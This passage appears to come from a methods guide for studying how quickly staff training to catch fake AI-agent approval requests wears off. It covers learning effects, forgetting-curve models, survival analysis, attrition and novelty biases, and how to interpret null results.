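However, each test may teach people something. Suppose the first test makes untrained staff four points better at catching the next, but adds nothing for trained staff. The gap between the two groups would fall from 6.4 points to 2.4, even though nobody had forgotten anything. An effect this large is plausible, since Hydari and colleagues estimated the effect of one failed test and its lesson at 1.4 to 7.1 points.

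Some precautions are easy to take. Tóth and colleagues never sent anyone the same email twice, and Lain and colleagues sent their emails in random order at random intervals. Neither precaution measures how much people learned from the tests themselves. To measure that, the firm needs to test some people only in the late wave. If they do worse than people from the same group who are taking their second test, practice is raising the scores of those tested twice.

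Giving feedback only to people who fail also biases the results, because those people were already more likely to fail again. Hydari and colleagues reduced this bias by weighting the records so that a click counted for less if the person's history had made it likely and for more if it was unexpected. The method works only if the records include everything that affects both clicking and later behaviour.

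### Estimating how fast the effect fades

A study with several delays can use all of its data in one model:

log odds of catching the test = a + b × trained + c × weeks + d × trained × weeks

The log odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and "trained" is 1 for trained staff and 0 for everyone else. c describes any change in untrained staff, and d, the interaction term, describes how the advantage of training changes each week. If b is positive and d is negative, the advantage is shrinking. The model should also include a term for each team to account for similarities between teammates.

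Researchers should convert the results back into percentages before calculating how much of the effect remains. In the illustration with gains of 18 and 6 points, training keeps a third of its effect when measured in percentage points and 48% when measured in log odds. Both calculations are valid, but percentage points show how many more attacks staff would catch. The firm should commit to that scale before it sees the data.

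The retained share also needs an interval that allows for error in both gains. The estimate of one third would have a 95% interval from about 6% to 69% with the reduced design, and from −24% to 142% with the full protocol. The wider interval includes both complete forgetting and no forgetting.

The straight-line model shows only whether the advantage shrinks. To describe the shape of the decline, researchers can compare the exponential formula used earlier with a power law such as R(t) = (1 + t)^(−b), in which forgetting slows over time, as it did in Ebbinghaus's data. The table shows each formula's predictions if both start at 100% and reach 60% after four weeks (S = 7.8 weeks, b = 0.32).

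| Weeks since training | Retained, exponential | Retained, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 80% |
| 4 | 60% | 60% |
| 12 | 22% | 44% |
| 26 | 4% | 35% |

These curves would lead an employer to opposite conclusions about an annual course. But if the original gain is 6.4 points, the curves differ by only two percentage points at 26 weeks. Telling them apart would take about 4,700 people per group at that delay alone, even if the rest of each curve were known exactly. Most studies should therefore fit both curves and report what each predicts. If the predictions for the date of the next refresher differ, the study hasn't established when to hold it.

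### Time until the first failure

A firm that tests its staff every month can also estimate how long people last before they first fail, using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study time until death or relapse. This method doesn't suit the protocol, which tests each person once and so shows only whether they failed on that date.

The basic quantity is the hazard, the share of people who fail a test among those taking it who have not failed before. Suppose 10 of 100 users fail in the first month and 40 of the others then leave the firm. If five of the remaining 50 fail in the second month, the hazard is 10% in both months, and the chance of getting through both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Dividing the 15 failures by the original 100 people gives a 15% failure rate, and so an 85% chance of getting through, because it counts everyone who left as a success. The 81% estimate is better,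 but it still assumes that the people who left would have failed as often as those who stayed.

A cumulative failure rate can look alarming even when nobody has become less careful. At the US health system, 9.7% of employees had clicked by the end of the first month and 56% by the end of the eighth. If employees had a constant 9.7% chance of clicking each month, about 56% would have clicked at least once by then (1 − 0.903⁸ ≈ 0.56).

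A falling hazard also does not show that people are learning. Suppose half of the users fail 20% of tests and the other half fail 2%. The hazard falls from 11% at the first test to 5% by the ninth, because most of the failure-prone users have failed once and dropped out of the count.

The same process can look like fading. Untrained staff fail sooner, so those who have not yet failed are increasingly the careful ones, and the trained group's advantage over them shrinks. Researchers can check for this by also analysing every test, including those taken after a first failure. The adjustment for teams applies here too, according to *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*.

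### Biases that can hide or imitate fading

People who leave the firm before a late test can make the late results look better or worse. At the health system, staff turnover made the size of each group vary between about 3,700 and 3,950. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends a diagram of how many people the researchers assigned, followed up and analysed, so that readers can see how many are missing. The firm can also repeat the analysis after limiting the one-week group to people who were still employed at week 26. Otherwise, the early results include people who left before week 26, while the late results don't.

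An upgrade to the agent partway through the study can change how often everyone catches fake requests. Comparing trained staff with the untrained group, tested in the same weeks, corrects for any change that affects both groups equally. This comparison doesn't help if the upgrade makes the course obsolete, for example by moving the detail that staff learned to check. Because the protocol starts teams in batches, researchers can check for this by comparing teams tested before an upgrade with teams tested after it, at the same delay since training.

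Using more than one agent gives another check. Yu and colleagues found that among code reviewers who had dealt with several agents, approval rates rose by similar amounts for three agents (8.7 to 9.8 points). An improvement in just one agent wouldn't produce this pattern. But the comparison covered only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, approvals of a fourth agent fell, and all the main agents received updates during the study.

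Exposure also changes, because some people use agents more as the months pass. Adjusting for the number of prompts each person saw after the course could remove part of the course's effect, because the course may make people give the agent less work. Researchers can instead group people by how much they used the agent before the study. If caution fades faster among heavy users in the untrained group, repetition is a more likely cause than time alone.

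Novelty can make early results too favourable. People look more closely at a new agent or an unfamiliar prompt, and a course may get attention for a week because colleagues are talking about it. The firm should start with people who have used the agent for at least a month, and report how much of both the one-week gain and the four-week gain remains.

When users switch approval prompts off, the share of fake requests caught can appear to rise when it has actually fallen. Suppose half of 1,000 users catch 25% of fake requests and the other half catch 2.2%, for an average of 13.6%. If half of the less careful group then switches prompts off, the rate among people who still see prompts rises to 17.4%, although nobody has become more careful. Across all 1,000 users, it falls to about 13%. The protocol avoids this error by counting users without prompts as not having caught the request. The study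 should also report how many people in each group changed their settings. If an automated check would have blocked the request, the researchers should record that separately, since the firm was protected but the user did nothing.

### What a null result would mean

A nonsignificant result can mean that training does nothing, that chance hid a real effect, or that the planners expected too large an effect. Gan warns that calculating a study's power afterwards from its own result doesn't help, because this only restates the p-value. The confidence interval is more useful.

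Suppose the firm tests 530 people per group, assigned individually, and both groups catch 13.6%. The interval for the effect of training would run from about −4 to +4 percentage points. The firm could rule out the 6.4-point gain it had hoped for, but not a gain of three points. It should decide before the study starts whether a three-point gain would justify the course.

A null result for fading is much easier to misread. If the same firm tested 530 people per group in each wave and found a 6.4-point gain both times, the interval for the change would run from about −6.3 to +6.3 points, so nearly the whole benefit could have disappeared. To claim that training lasts, the firm needs an interval narrow enough to exclude any loss that would matter to it. The estimate by Ho and colleagues for time since the annual course was that precise.

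The untrained group could also show no decline over 26 weeks. That would suggest caution was stable during the study, but people who had already used the agent for a year might have lost most of their caution long before the study began. The firm could test this by giving the same fake requests to new users at random points in their first few weeks.
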